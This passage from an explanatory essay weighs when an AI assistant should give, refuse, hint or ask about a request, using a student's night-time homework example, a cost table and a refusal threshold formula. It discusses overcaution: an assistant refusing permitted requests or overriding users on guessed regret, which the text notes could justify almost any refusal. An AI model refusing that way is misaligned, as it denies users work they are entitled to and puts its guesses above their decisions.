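The last rule gives the right answer almost by definition, but only if the assistant knows what the user would endorse. The assistant can't observe this and has to guess, and the rule places no limit on how confidently it may override the user. It can use the guess to decide what to suggest or when to ask, but a refusal is much harder to justify on that basis.

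### Stakes, reversibility and the cost of asking

How much the assistant should interfere also depends on how much harm each mistake does. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that the student regrets five of every eight solutions. Say the student loses 4 points when they get a solution they regret, because they can't get the practice back, and also loses 4 points when the assistant refuses a solution they would not have regretted. They lose 1 point for a question and half a point for having to repeat a request.

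| Reply | Average cost per request |
|---|---|
| Give the solution | 2.5 |
| Refuse it | 1.5 |
| Ask, if the student answers as they would in the morning | 1.0 |
| Ask, if the student always picks the solution at night | 3.5 |
| Give a hint, then the solution if the student asks again | 1.6 |

A question is the best reply if the student answers it well and the worst if they don't, because the student then has the drawbacks of both the question and the solution. It would be better to ask the student on a calm afternoon what the assistant should do at night. The last row assumes that everyone who wouldn't regret the solution insists on it, as do half of those who would. This option does almost as well as refusing and leaves the decision with the student. If a hint turns out to be a mistake, the assistant can also give the solution a minute later, whereas the student can't unread a solution.

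Asking the manager one question might take a minute, and it could save up to 100 minutes if the manager spends two minutes shortening each of 50 drafts. The assistant could also show a short and a long version of the next email, which would take little effort and be easy to reverse.

Higher stakes seem to favor interference. If a regretted choice does harm L and a mistaken refusal does harm W, refusing is better than complying when the chance of regret exceeds W/(W + L). If L and W are both 4, this threshold is 50%. If L rises to 40, the threshold falls to about 9%, so the assistant could justify refusing on quite weak evidence that the user will regret the choice. The objection from paternalism is strongest here, because the assistant estimates both the chance of regret and the size of the harm, and could justify almost any refusal by exaggerating either.

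But higher stakes also make asking a question a better option relative to complying or refusing. At a 9% chance of regret, complying and refusing each lose about 3.6 points on average, while asking still loses only 1. When a serious mistake seems possible, an assistant therefore usually has more reason to check with the user than to refuse. OpenAI's advice on side effects is similar. When a user asks a model to delete old promotional emails, OpenAI wants it to suggest archiving them instead, so that the user can get them back. For the resignation letter, the assistant could write the draft immediately and save its question until the user asks it to send the letter.
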